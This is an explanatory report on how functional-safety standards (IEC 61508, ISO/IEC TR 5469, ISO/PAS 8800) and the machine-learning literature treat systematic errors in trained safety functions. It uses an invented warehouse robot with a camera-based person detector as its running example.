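# Preventing systematic errors in machine-learned safety functions

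## Safety functions, systematic failures and how a model is trained

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with devices that keep other equipment from hurting people, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand crosses it, or a valve that closes when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Such a device performs a safety function, which is a function that achieves or maintains a safe state of equipment with respect to a specific hazardous event. Engineers used to build safety functions from relays and later from software, and in both cases somebody wrote down beforehand what the function had to do. Machine learning lets them build functions that nobody knows how to write down in full, such as recognising a person in a camera image. It also introduces new sources of error. Because of something in its data or training, a model can give the wrong output every time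 it receives a certain kind of input, until somebody changes the model. The practices for preventing such errors draw on functional safety and machine learning, which developed separately and use some of the same words for different things.

### The warehouse robot

This report uses one invented example throughout. A mobile robot weighing about 300 kilograms carries crates along warehouse aisles that people also use. A camera on its front sends images to an onboard computer, which runs a trained model called the person detector. The model estimates whether somebody is in the robot's path. If it detects someone, the computer cuts the drive power and applies the brakes.

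The terms used here to describe the robot come from IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on artificial intelligence in functional safety, adopts the standard's main terms, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints that report unchanged. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the moving mass of the robot. A hazardous event is an event that may result in harm, here the robot driving into somebody. The safe state is a standstill with the brakes on. The warehouse is an easy case because the robot has such a state, whereas an aircraft in flight does not. The safety function is "stop before reaching a person". The camera, the model, the computer and the brakes perform it together, so the model is only one element of it.

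Engineers derive a safety function from a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They list the ways the robot could hurt someone, both in its intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker taking a short cut through an aisle reserved for robots. For each, they judge the severity and probability of the harm, which together make up the risk, and decide how far the risk must fall to be tolerable. The technical report in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition ranks the remedies, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and then information for users. A lighter or slower robot would therefore be the preferred remedy, and the person detector, as a protective device, has to handle the risk that remains after that. For the warehouse, the HARA might result in a requirement that the robot stop before touching any person in its path, with a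 figure for how dependably it must do so.

### Failures from wear and failures from mistakes

IEC 61508 classes every failure of a safety-related system as either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from one or more of the ways hardware degrades. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or a similar factor can eliminate it. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, quotes both definitions with their notes in a mailing-list post, *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018).

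A random hardware failure on the robot might occur in the contactor, the heavy switch that cuts the drive power, if its contacts weld together after years of use. Nobody can predict the day this will happen, but a manufacturer with records of thousands of contactors can estimate how often it does. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Failures and Failure Classification*, the failure rate is roughly constant during a component's useful life but changes during its early running-in period and once it begins to wear out.

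As an example of a systematic failure, suppose the engineers measured the braking distance with an empty robot and wrote that figure into the specification. Every fully loaded robot then stops too late. Fitting a new controller of the same type doesn't fix the problem, and anyone can reproduce the failure by loading a robot and stepping in front of it. Both points appear in general terms in the notes that Ladkin quotes: repair without modification will usually leave the cause in place, and simulating the cause can induce the failure.

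The word "random" misleads people with a background in statistics. In IEC 61508, Ladkin remarks, it simply "means that your kit breaks", and any other failure counts as systematic, however irregularly it occurs. He also points out that the IEC's dependability committee defines systematic failure differently in its part of the IEC vocabulary, so the term needs a reference to IEC 61508 to be exact.

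All software failures are systematic. A program does not wear out, and given the same inputs and internal state, it produces the same output every time. If a decaying memory cell corrupts the program, that is a hardware failure. Software failures come from errors people made in the requirements, design or code. These errors can go unnoticed for years and then seem to cause failures at random, because the conditions that expose them occur at irregular times.

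When safety functions consisted of hardware alone, the main concern was random failure, and engineers could add up component failure rates to show that a function was good enough. Software shifted the concern to systematic failures, which come from mistakes made during design and development. According to the notes to the IEC definitions, the rate of these failures is difficult to estimate accurately with statistics because the events leading to them are hard to predict. Duplicating components helps against wear, but the certification company exida notes in its glossary entry *Systematic failure* that simple redundancy does not prevent systematic failures. For example, two controllers with the same wrong braking distance will both brake too late.

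The standards committees therefore decided, as exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* recounts, to count random failures in the probability calculation and leave out systematic ones. For systematic failures, the standard instead prescribes ways of working, with tables of techniques for specifying, designing, coding and testing software. The draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified" and that the requirements for avoiding them rest on industrial experience and judgement. Yet a developer who meets all the requirements may claim that the safety function achieves its numerical target. For the software share of a safety function, the number therefore represents a degree of care in development rather than a measured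 probability of failure.

### Safety integrity levels

The numerical targets come in four safety integrity levels (SILs), SIL 1 being the least demanding and SIL 4 the most. How the standard expresses a target depends on how often the safety function has to act. A function in low-demand operation, which has to act no more than once a year, gets a limit on the average probability that it fails dangerously when called upon. One in high-demand or continuous operation gets a limit on dangerous failures per hour. The instrument maker PR electronics prints the ranges on a poster:

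| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

The bottom of the SIL 4 row is also the lowest target that the standard allows for a single safety-related system. According to the draft, these limits represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

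Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* shows how to derive a safety integrity level (SIL) from a tolerable risk. In low-demand operation, the level depends on how often the demand arises and how often the hazardous event is tolerable. For example, if overpressure occurs in a pressure vessel once in ten years and the operator will tolerate one uncontrolled overpressure in 2,000 years, the vessel's shut-off valve may fail at most once in 200 demands, a probability of 0.005, which is SIL 2. In high-demand operation, demands are so frequent that nearly every dangerous failure soon leads to the hazardous event, so the permitted failure rate equals the permitted rate of the event.

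People step in front of the warehouse robot many times a shift, so its stopping function is high-demand. If the HARA called for SIL 2, the function would have to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous operation for one robot, but about fourteen months for a fleet of a hundred.

A SIL applies to a whole safety function. Each element of the function, such as a controller or a piece of software, has its own rating against systematic faults, called its systematic capability, which also runs from 1 to 4. The rating expresses confidence that the element is free enough of systematic faults for use in a function of the corresponding SIL, as long as its user follows the maker's instructions. Higher ratings require stricter development methods. ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, lists three things an engineer must check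 before claiming a SIL: the failure figure from the table, limits on the hardware architecture (including how many faults it can tolerate), and the systematic capability of each device along with the method used to design the function. A controller whose components rarely fail, but whose software was developed using a process fit only for systematic capability 1, does not on its own support a SIL 2 function.

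People often confuse the SIL that a function requires with the systematic capability that an element has achieved. IEC (2026) lists a clearer distinction between the two among the changes in the third edition. Voting on that edition closes on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, so the 2010 edition is still in force.

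### How a model learns from examples

The person detector is the product of supervised learning, in which a computer program adjusts a model until its outputs match answers that people have supplied. The developers first collect pictures, say 100,000 of them, from robots driving around the warehouse. People go through the pictures and mark each one with a 1 if somebody is in the robot's path and a 0 if nobody is. The mark is the label, and a picture with its label is an example. (Real detectors usually learn from boxes drawn around each person, but the principle is the same.)

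The model is a long formula that takes the brightness values of a picture's pixels and produces a score between 0 and 1, which the developers treat as the probability that a person is there. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. They start at random values, so the first scores are useless.

To improve them, the training program needs a measure of how wrong a score is. This is the loss function. A common choice, called cross-entropy, sets the loss at −ln(p) for a picture with a person in it and at −ln(1 − p) for a picture without one, where p is the score. If a person is present, a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a score of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Training looks for the parameters, written θ, that make the average loss over all N training examples small:

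L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ; θ) is the score the model gives the picture, and ℓ is the loss for that example. The program takes a small batch of pictures, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, shifts each parameter a little in that direction, and moves on to the next batch. After many passes through the examples, the scores mostly agree with the labels. The developers then choose a threshold, perhaps 0.2, and the robot stops when the score is above it. With a lower threshold, the robot misses fewer people but makes more needless stops.

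The developers want the model to generalise, meaning to perform well on new pictures, and a small loss on the training pictures is little evidence that it will. A model with millions of parameters can nearly memorise the training pictures, including their quirks, and then do badly on new ones. This is called overfitting, and its usual sign is that the loss keeps falling on the training pictures while it rises on others. The developers therefore divide the examples before they begin, for instance into 80,000 for a training set, 10,000 for a validation set and 10,000 for a test set. Only the training set shapes the parameters directly. The developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and to decide how large to make it, when to stop training and where to set the threshold. Because they keep the version that does best on the validation set, its result there somewhat overstates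 how well it performs. They therefore hold back the test set until every choice is final, then use it to estimate how the finished model will perform.

That estimate holds for pictures like the ones in the test set. If all 100,000 came from one warehouse in summer, a good test result is weak evidence of how the model will perform at a site with different lamps, or in January, when the staff wear dark padded coats. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in operation and those used to train and test it. Drift is a distribution shift that develops over time. Distribution shift is one reason developers state an operational design domain, the conditions under which the model is designed to work.

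"Validation" is the word most likely to cause misunderstanding between the two fields. In machine learning, it means the comparing and tuning just described, which a team may do dozens of times a week on stored images. In safety engineering, it means checking, with evidence, that the complete system meets its safety requirements in its intended use. The life cycle in the IEC draft puts overall safety validation after installation and commissioning. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a detector has passed validation before any robot has used it to brake for a person.

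### Where the behaviour comes from

Suppose the robot had a laser scanner instead of the camera and was required to stop if any distance reading ahead was below two metres. A programmer can implement this requirement in a few lines of code. A reviewer can check the code against the requirement, and a tester can use the requirement to choose test readings such as 1.99 and 2.01 metres. If the robot fails to stop, either the code departs from the specification or the specification is wrong, and in both cases somebody can find the error and correct it.

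For the person detector, the requirement still exists at the top ("stop for people"), but nobody breaks it down into rules about shapes and pixels. The technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints describes functions of this kind as "less specification-driven and more driven by observation of the data". The labels determine what counts as a person, including whether a pair of legs under a raised pallet does, and the loss determines which mistakes matter. In the formula above, a missed person and a false detection add the same loss if the model is equally confident in each, although they would never get the same rating in the HARA. Developers can give missed people more weight, but that weight is then a safety requirement written as a number in a training script.

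Averaging the loss over all the training pictures can also hide rare failures. Suppose 80 of the 80,000 pictures show somebody kneeling to pick up a dropped parcel, and the model gives each of these a score of 0.05, far below the threshold for stopping. Together they add only 0.003 to the average loss. Training can easily settle at such a point, and a developer who watches only the average would see no cause for alarm. As the technical report describes in general terms, the more often common cases recur in the data, the more they pull a model away from rare but real ones. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the British-based Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), adds that such an algorithm inherits the imperfections of its data and the assumptions behind the statistical techniques.

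The established methods against systematic failures apply to the steps that turn a written requirement into code. Those steps are largely missing for a trained model, and the IET guidance concludes that developers will have to close the gap with a different kind of safety argument. When the robot drives on towards the kneeling worker, a reviewer who searches the program for the mistake may well find that every line is correct.

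## What makes a trained model's error systematic

When training ends, the developers freeze the person detector's parameters, so it becomes as repeatable as any other software. If the robot drives on towards a kneeling worker and the developers later run the stored image through the model, they get the same score, on that robot or on any other with the same software. The exception is that some processors add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits of a score and very occasionally push it across the threshold. The misses still look random in operation because the camera hardly ever delivers the same image twice. If the worker moves an arm or a lamp flickers, the score can go from 0.15 to 0.25, past the threshold of 0.2. The technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints likewise says that AI models are often deterministic, but that their output seems probabilistic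 because a complex environment has more states than anybody can check.

A systematic error of a model is a wrong output that recurs whenever an identifiable kind of input recurs, and that somebody can trace to the specification, the data, the training or the deployment. To prevent errors, engineers need to know what kind of situation produces them and what they could change. A person must be able to recognise the kind of input without running the model. Otherwise "images the detector gets wrong" would count as a kind, and every error would be systematic by definition. Repeatability alone is too broad a test to be useful, because nearly all of a frozen model's errors are repeatable, including one on a freak image that will never come up again.

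### Fifty missed people

Suppose the developers test the finished detector on 10,000 new images, each with one person in the robot's path, and it misses 50 of them (0.5%). In 200 of the images, the person is crouching. If posture made no difference, the detector would miss about one of those 200, but it misses 40. Its miss rate is therefore 20% for crouching people and about 0.1% for the rest (10 of 9,800). With only 200 images, the 20% is a rough estimate (the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 26%), but even 15% is far above 0.1%.

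The overall miss rate depends on how often people crouch. If q is the share of images that show someone crouching, then

miss rate = 0.20 · q + 0.001 · (1 − q)

In the test set, q is 0.02, which gives the 0.5% miss rate. At a new site where staff pick goods from floor-level shelves, q might be 0.20. The miss rate would then be about 4.1%, roughly eight times as high, even though the model's parameters are unchanged.

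The detector finds 160 of the 200 crouching people, so crouching cannot be the whole cause. Perhaps most of the 40 misses show someone in dark clothes on a dark floor, and the miss rate for that combination is 90%. The developers could keep narrowing the description until it fits only the images the model gets wrong, but that description would be useless for predicting the next miss. In practice, "recurs whenever" has to mean that the error rate is much higher for one kind of image than for others and stays high on new images of that kind.

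A systematic error also defeats the common remedy of checking several successive images. The camera takes many images a second, so the robot could stop if the detector finds a person in any one of five successive images. If the misses on crouching people were independent, the detector would miss all five only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). But a worker bent over a parcel looks almost the same in all five images, so a miss on the first makes misses on the others likely. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) notes more generally that later processing can filter out sporadic errors spread over many inputs, but consecutive errors may be harder to detect.

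### Neighbouring terms

A random hardware fault can have the same result as a systematic error. If a memory cell holding one of the model's parameters flips, the robot may fail to stop for somebody standing in plain view. Developers can usually tell the two apart by running the stored image on a healthy computer to see whether the miss disappears. Slow wear is harder to classify. A lens that clouds over the years is a hardware problem, but the model receives blurred images unlike any in its training data, and its misses on them are systematic. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) counts ageing sensors among the sources of distribution shift.

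If a stack of crates hides a worker completely, the pixels are the same whether or not the worker is there, so no training can make the model right in both cases. Researchers call this uncertainty in the data aleatoric, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge and which better data can reduce. Abrecht and colleagues give the heavily occluded pedestrian as an example of what a model cannot necessarily learn from a single type of sensor. Changing the model cannot correct this kind of miss. But a robot that passes a blind corner at full speed has a design flaw, which engineers can remove by slowing the robot or mounting a second sensor overhead, so the failure of the safety function is systematic in the sense of IEC 61508.

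Functional insufficiency is a car-industry term for a shortfall that can cause harm although nothing is broken. It comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), and includes insufficiencies of specification (the developers asked for the wrong thing or left something out) and insufficiencies of performance (the system cannot do what they asked). Abrecht and colleagues set out the sequence of events in that standard. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency, and the element then produces a wrong output, which they call an output insufficiency and which may lead to hazardous behaviour. In the warehouse, the functional insufficiency is the detector's weakness with crouching people, which exists even when nobody is crouching. A crouching worker is the triggering condition, and the low score is the output insufficiency. A systematic error is an output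 insufficiency that recurs under the same triggering condition.

Under IEC 61508, the crouching case counts as a systematic failure. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, uses different categories, and its abstract lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors separately (ISO, 2024). A miss caused by sparse training data would seem to be an output insufficiency, and a programming mistake a systematic error. Engineers from the two industries can therefore agree on why a detector failed but disagree on whether to call the failure systematic.

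Statisticians use "systematic error" to mean bias, as in a scale that always reads two kilograms too high. Bias in this sense is an average error, so a detector can have none and still fail a particular group. For example, its scores might be too low for crouching people and slightly too high for everyone else, leaving the mean score correct. In machine learning, "bias" can also mean an imbalance in the data. Developers sometimes create one on purpose by adding pictures of rare cases. This may prevent a systematic error, but Abrecht and colleagues warn that it can worsen performance on other cases.

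### Where the errors originate

An error can enter at any step between the first requirement and the working robot. Early errors are often the hardest to find because they carry over into the tests. If the requirement is only "stop for people", with no mention of posture, the staff who collect the training pictures and those who assemble the test set have no reason to look for crouching workers. Burton gives "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a superficial requirement. Developers would have to add which characteristics make up a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of occlusion the system must detect one, and how many times in a row it can miss one before the vehicle does something unsafe.

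Even when the specification is complete, the data can lack cases or contain misleading patterns. *Domino* (2022), a paper on discovering systematic errors, gives medical examples of both. Fracture detectors trained on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital did worse on cervical fractures, which were rare in the data. In photographs of skin lesions, coloured charts appeared mostly beside benign lesions, and a classifier did badly on malignant lesions with a chart beside them. In the warehouse, if nearly everyone in the training pictures wears a yellow vest, the detector may come to depend on the vest, and collecting another 100,000 pictures of people in vests would not help.

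Wrong labels do most damage when they are consistently wrong. Abrecht and colleagues note that a small amount of label noise in training can help a model generalise, but that poor or wrong labels may introduce systematic errors. One of the medical cases in *Domino* involves weak supervision, in which developers generate labels with rough automatic methods instead of having people mark each example. These methods can miss coherent groups of cases, and the trained model may then underperform on the same groups. Ordinary testing may not reveal this. If labellers are told to ignore anyone partly behind a pallet, the test images have the same wrong labels as the training images, and the test counts each miss as correct.

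The report in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will encode the intended behaviour. Models also make errors when the test images come from the same source as the training images, a condition that favours them. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, puts the best accuracy on ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs, at close to 91%, so the best model gets about one photograph in eleven wrong.

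Engineers usually convert the detector so that it can run on the robot's small computer. They may store each parameter with fewer digits (quantisation) or delete parameters that seem unimportant (pruning). Both can reduce performance, and the Bureau of Indian Standards edition calls for a careful analysis of that risk. For example, a part of the network that responds to crouching people may rarely activate because such people are rare, and pruning could then delete it as unimportant.

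The last group of causes arises at deployment, through distribution shift. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish domain mismatch, such as a different camera or different brightness normalisation, from changes in the world over time, such as the arrival of electric scooters. A detector would generally class scooter riders as pedestrians. The right answer can also change while the images stay the same. If the operator raises the robot's speed, a person who used to be at a safe distance is now too close, so an image that was rightly scored low should now score high.

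### Two schemes for ordering the causes

Burton, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, arranges such causes as a chain. A cause in the data or the model's design leads to an insufficiency in the trained model. Certain inputs expose the insufficiency as an error in the output, which becomes a failure if later processing does not compensate for it. In his example of a pedestrian detector, one type of error is the false negative, where the detector misses a person. The underlying insufficiency can be a lack of generalisation, which he attributes to under-specification and problems of "scalable oversight", the difficulty of supervising training closely enough over so many cases. He lists two countermeasures, a balanced training set during design and a comparison with other sensor data during operation, each with a metric to show how well it works. The crouching case fits this example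 almost exactly.

Abrecht and three colleagues at Bosch focus mostly on the causes. They define a safety concern as a source of a functional insufficiency in a deep neural network, the many-layered type of model used for images, and list fourteen concerns in four groups: the open world in which the vehicle drives, the data, the characteristics of the networks, and analysis and evaluation. They deliberately leave out countermeasures, arguing that a countermeasure usually has to fit one particular system, whereas a list of concerns can carry over from one project to the next.

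| Origin of the error | Causes in Burton's pedestrian example | Entries in the Bosch catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Under-specification | Limited specifiability of the operational design domain; misalignment of intention, specification and implementation |
| Data | Spurious correlations in the training data | Insufficient coverage of the domain; data biases |
| Labels | None named | Insufficient labelling quality |
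| Training | Sensitivity to minor input changes; uncalibrated confidence values | Idiosyncrasies of model building; brittleness; problems in quantifying uncertainty |
| Conversion | None named | None |
| Deployment | Distribution shift | Distribution shift over time; domain mismatch |

The remaining four concerns in the catalogue are data leakage, incomprehensibility, performance measures that ignore safety, and unknown predictions for rare cases. Most of the disagreement between the schemes is about entries like these. Burton treats the lack of explainability as an exacerbating factor that weakens the countermeasures and makes causes harder to trace. Abrecht and colleagues class it as a safety concern, which they define as a source of insufficiency. Burton's classification seems more accurate. Developers who understood the detector would find out sooner why it misses crouching people, but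 their lack of understanding does not cause the misses. Similarly, the average of 0.5% made the 40 misses easy to overlook but caused none of them. A team that wants to prevent errors needs both kinds of entry, but it should know which kind it has to fix to remove an error.

Neither covers model conversion. Burton leaves software and hardware faults in the platform that runs the model to the established functional-safety standards. If a conversion works exactly as its programmers intended but makes the model less accurate on crouching people, that is not obviously a platform fault, so it could be missed by both disciplines.

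Burton urged the standards committees working at the time to adopt a causal model. Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), now covers a cause-and-effect chain and classes of root causes.

### What "exclude" can mean

Burton writes the strictest requirement on a machine-learned system M as

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For every input i that meets the assumptions A, such as a clean lens and working lamps, the output must meet the guarantee G, here a stop for any person in the path. This would exclude errors altogether. Since nobody can in practice prove it for all inputs, Burton uses a weaker condition, that the guarantee must hold with at least a stated probability among inputs that meet the assumptions. Developers who work to that condition reduce the errors and bound the remainder, but the bound's reliability depends on how well they know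 the mix of inputs. If the stated probability were 99%, the detector would pass on the test images with 99.5% and fail at the new site with 95.9%.

A separate bound for crouching people is less sensitive to the mix. If the developers retrain the model and it then finds all of 300 new crouching people, they can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of people like them. This test only bounds the miss rate, but developers can remove some causes completely. If the misses came from a program that swapped the red and blue values of each pixel, they could correct the order, and anyone could verify the repair by comparing a few pixels.

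The ten misses among people who were not crouching may have nothing in common that anyone can see. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) observes that it is often hard to identify the systematic problem behind individual errors. Under IEC 61508, a resulting failure of the robot would still count as systematic. Under the narrower definition, nobody can tell whether the misses are systematic until somebody finds the kind of input involved. Any ten images will share something, say a grey jacket and a shelf on the left, so the developers have to take new pictures with grey jackets and left-hand shelves and see whether the misses recur. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) argues for searching along features that already appear in the description of the operational design domain, because developers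 can then collect more data with those features or give existing examples more weight. Such a search can miss a cause that the description does not mention. As long as the cause of an error is unknown, developers can only reduce and bound the error.

Adversarial inputs are images altered slightly, usually with the help of an optimisation program, so that a model gives a wrong answer. The changes can be too small for people to notice, and researchers have also produced the effect with stickers on real objects. A printed patch that makes the detector overlook its wearer every time causes a systematic error under any definition, and the kind of input is easy to describe. But the error has no natural frequency, because the attacker decides how often the patch appears, so a bound on the average miss rate means little. Over a very small range, however, "exclude" can have its full meaning, because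 for some networks it is possible to prove that no change to a given image below a certain size will alter the model's answer. The proof covers only small changes to that one image, and it doesn't show that the original answer was correct. According to the report in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, extending such guarantees to large networks remains a challenge.

Finally, suppose the developers train the detector twice with the same data and settings but different random starting values. Both versions miss 0.5% of people in the test, but one has trouble with crouching people and the other with people carrying ladders. Abrecht and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that two implementations can perform equally well by their loss functions and have completely different insufficiencies. Chance determines which weakness appears, but only once, during training. The developers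 then copy the trained model to all hundred robots in the fleet, so every robot has trouble with the same people. The error is therefore systematic for each frozen version, and the developers can look for it and repair it. However, the repair involves training again, which may produce a different weakness, and the old version's test results no longer apply. The developers can lower the chance that the training procedure produces a bad version, but they can't rule it out. Comparing the two versions image by image would reveal the problems with crouching people and ladders, because the versions disagree about them, but it would not reveal a situation absent from the data both learned from.

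## How IEC 61508 and its AI guidance treat trained models

Part 3 of IEC 61508 contains tables of techniques against systematic software failures. It assumes that developers build software in steps and can compare the result of each step with the one before. The brake controller and the code that runs the person detector fit this assumption, but the detector's learned parameters do not. Standards committees published a technical report on this problem in 2024 and are now drafting follow-up requirements.

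### How part 3 works against mistakes

Part 3 applies to the program that calculates when the robot must start braking. The developers first write a software safety requirements specification, then design the architecture, work out the detailed design and write the code. They test in the reverse order, checking each module against the detailed design, the assembled software against the architecture, and the finished software against the safety requirements. Engineers call this the V-model because the two sequences form a V when drawn. Anyone who changes the program later must return to the earliest step that the change affects and repeat the work from there. The draft third edition, whose contents list IEC (2025) has released, keeps the same steps.

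For each step, a table lists techniques "graded against the required systematic capability" (IEC, 2010). Each technique is highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or given no recommendation either way. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is not recommended, has to justify the decision during safety planning and agree it with the assessor.

Structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests run, is one example of the grading. At SIL 1, the 2010 edition highly recommends only that the tests enter every subroutine. At SIL 2 they should also run every statement, and at SIL 3 every branch. At SIL 4 they should also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

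Traceability connects the steps. A reviewer traces each requirement forwards to the design, code and tests that fulfil it, and backwards to the safety need behind it. In the earlier example, the engineers measured the robot's braking distance with no load. A reviewer who traced that figure back to "stop with any permitted load" would have had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

Finally, someone who did not do the work assesses it. The higher the SIL, the more independent the assessor must be, from another person in the same team up to a separate organisation. The third edition will define three levels of independence, according to the list of changes to part 4 in IEC (2026).

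### The 2010 entry on artificial intelligence

Table A.2 of IEC 61508 part 3, which covers software architecture, includes entries for "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration". In the 2010 edition, both have no recommendation at SIL 1 and are "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. People sometimes claim that the standard forbids machine learning, and they usually have these two entries in mind.

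Part 7 of the standard describes both techniques. In fault correction, AI-based programs forecast and correct faults, or support maintenance and supervision, while the system is running. On the robot, such a program might detect implausible camera images and devise its own way to compensate. In dynamic reconfiguration, a system detects that one of its resources has failed and moves its functions to resources that still work. The robot might move its person detector to a spare processor when the main one breaks down.

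The two entries don't apply to the person detector, because it makes the safety function's main decision instead of correcting faults in it, and its parameters stay fixed after training. Where the entries do apply, "not recommended" requires the developer to justify using the technique but doesn't ban it. A developer can't take either point as permission to use the detector, because it still has to satisfy all the other tables.

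Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, read the standard more strictly. They cite the same table and conclude that current functional-safety standards do not allow, or strongly prohibit, safety requirements that include probabilistic behaviour, designs with an explicit probability of failing to meet a requirement, and "recursive learning as dynamic reconfiguration". Applying the last of these to a frozen detector seems to stretch the term, because the detector changes only through regular updates that people manage through a process. The comparison would be reasonable for a robot that adjusted its own parameters during a shift, and an annex to the 2024 technical report makes it too, but the annex distinguishes such learning from managed updates.

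Morikawa and Matsubara have a better argument, which holds whatever Table A.2 permits. A conventional program works as designed, so a reliable development process is a reason to trust it. A trained model can give wrong outputs even if its developers followed a reliable process in full. A developer who cites the process as evidence of safety has to answer this objection.

They propose five design concepts for using such models: a separate safety monitor, three or more redundant models, an assessed development process, a measured rate of dangerous failures, and a record of successful use. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, it takes on the full SIL and the model no longer counts as safety-related. A certified laser scanner that stopped the robot for any obstacle could be such a monitor. The person detector might still make driving smoother, but the safety case would no longer depend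 on it.

### Usage levels and technology classes

Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describe how the ISO and IEC committee on AI developed the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in liaison with a task force from the team that maintains part 3 of IEC 61508. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the report, mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report gives developers an example scheme for classifying AI by its role in the system and by how far existing standards can deal with it.

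The role determines the usage level. The report's definitions are on the left, with possible warehouse cases on the right:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system; automated decisions possible | Person detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system; no automated decisions | Model that tells a technician the lens may be dirty |
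| B1 | Development tool; the resulting function can make automated decisions | Tool that generates code for the brake controller |
| B2 | Development tool; no automated decisions by the function | Tool that helps develop a warning display for technicians |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Route planner that sends robots down emptier aisles |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect | Crate counter on an isolated computer |

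The route planner belongs in level C because it changes how often the robot has to stop for a person. The report gives a changed demand rate as an example of an indirect effect.

An element belongs to technology Class I if developers can build and review it using existing functional-safety standards. It belongs to Class II if those standards are not enough but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. If they can't, it belongs to Class III. One component can contain elements of different classes. For example, the mathematical library that multiplies the numbers in a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

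The report allows developers to treat a trained model as Class I if they can analyse and verify its parameters after training. For example, a straight line fitted to 500 measurements of braking distance at different loads has two parameters, and an engineer can check both against the physics of the brakes. Developers cannot do this for a network with millions of parameters, because the parameters do not correspond to steps in human reasoning.

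The report combines levels and classes in a table. For Class I, developers can apply existing risk-reduction concepts. For Class III, no suitable set of properties and methods was known at the time of publication. For Class II, the table has the same entry, "appropriate set of requirements", at every level from A1 to C, and developers have to derive that set from existing safety concepts and the literature that the report reviews. Developers of the person detector therefore can't tell from the table how much more evidence a brake trigger needs than a route planner. The table restricts learning at these five levels to the development phase. It allows learning during operation only at level D, where existing concepts apply to all three classes.

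### Classifying the person detector

One worked example in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition resembles the warehouse robot. It is a mobile platform that carries materials around an industrial warehouse. A neural network uses images from the platform's cameras to estimate the distance to everything in view, and ordinary software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional scene and stops the motor if something is too close.

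The developers classify the person detector in the same way, first separating the learned part from the rest. Existing standards cover the brakes, the brake controller, the program that compares the score with the threshold of 0.2, and the code that runs the network. That leaves the network with its parameters. Its usage level is A1, because a score above the threshold stops the robot without anybody's approval. If the HARA calls for SIL 2, the function needs SIL 2 whether or not it contains AI.

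The developers next determine the class. They rule out Class I because nobody can verify the parameters by reading them. To decide between Classes II and III, they use the report's three-stage realization principle, which divides an AI system into data acquisition, knowledge induction (which includes training) and the processing that generates outputs. These stages describe the system from the perspective of its data and do not replace the safety life cycle.

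For each stage, the developers choose desirable properties, such as robustness or verifiability. They divide each property into topics, find methods for each one, and set criteria for accepting the results. They must then make an overall argument that these criteria fit a general principle of acceptable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

The detector's trouble with crouching people illustrates verifiability in the third stage. One topic is how to assess the network's performance, which requires a definition of a correct output. The developers might define it as a score above 0.2 whenever any part of a person is in the robot's path. They also have to choose between metrics for single images and for sequences. An image-level metric gives the share of crouching people the detector misses, which was 20% in the earlier test. A sequence-level metric gives the share of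 approaches in which the detector fails to find the person early enough to brake. This is closer to the hazard, and the developers can't calculate it from the image-level metric because misses tend to cluster in successive images.

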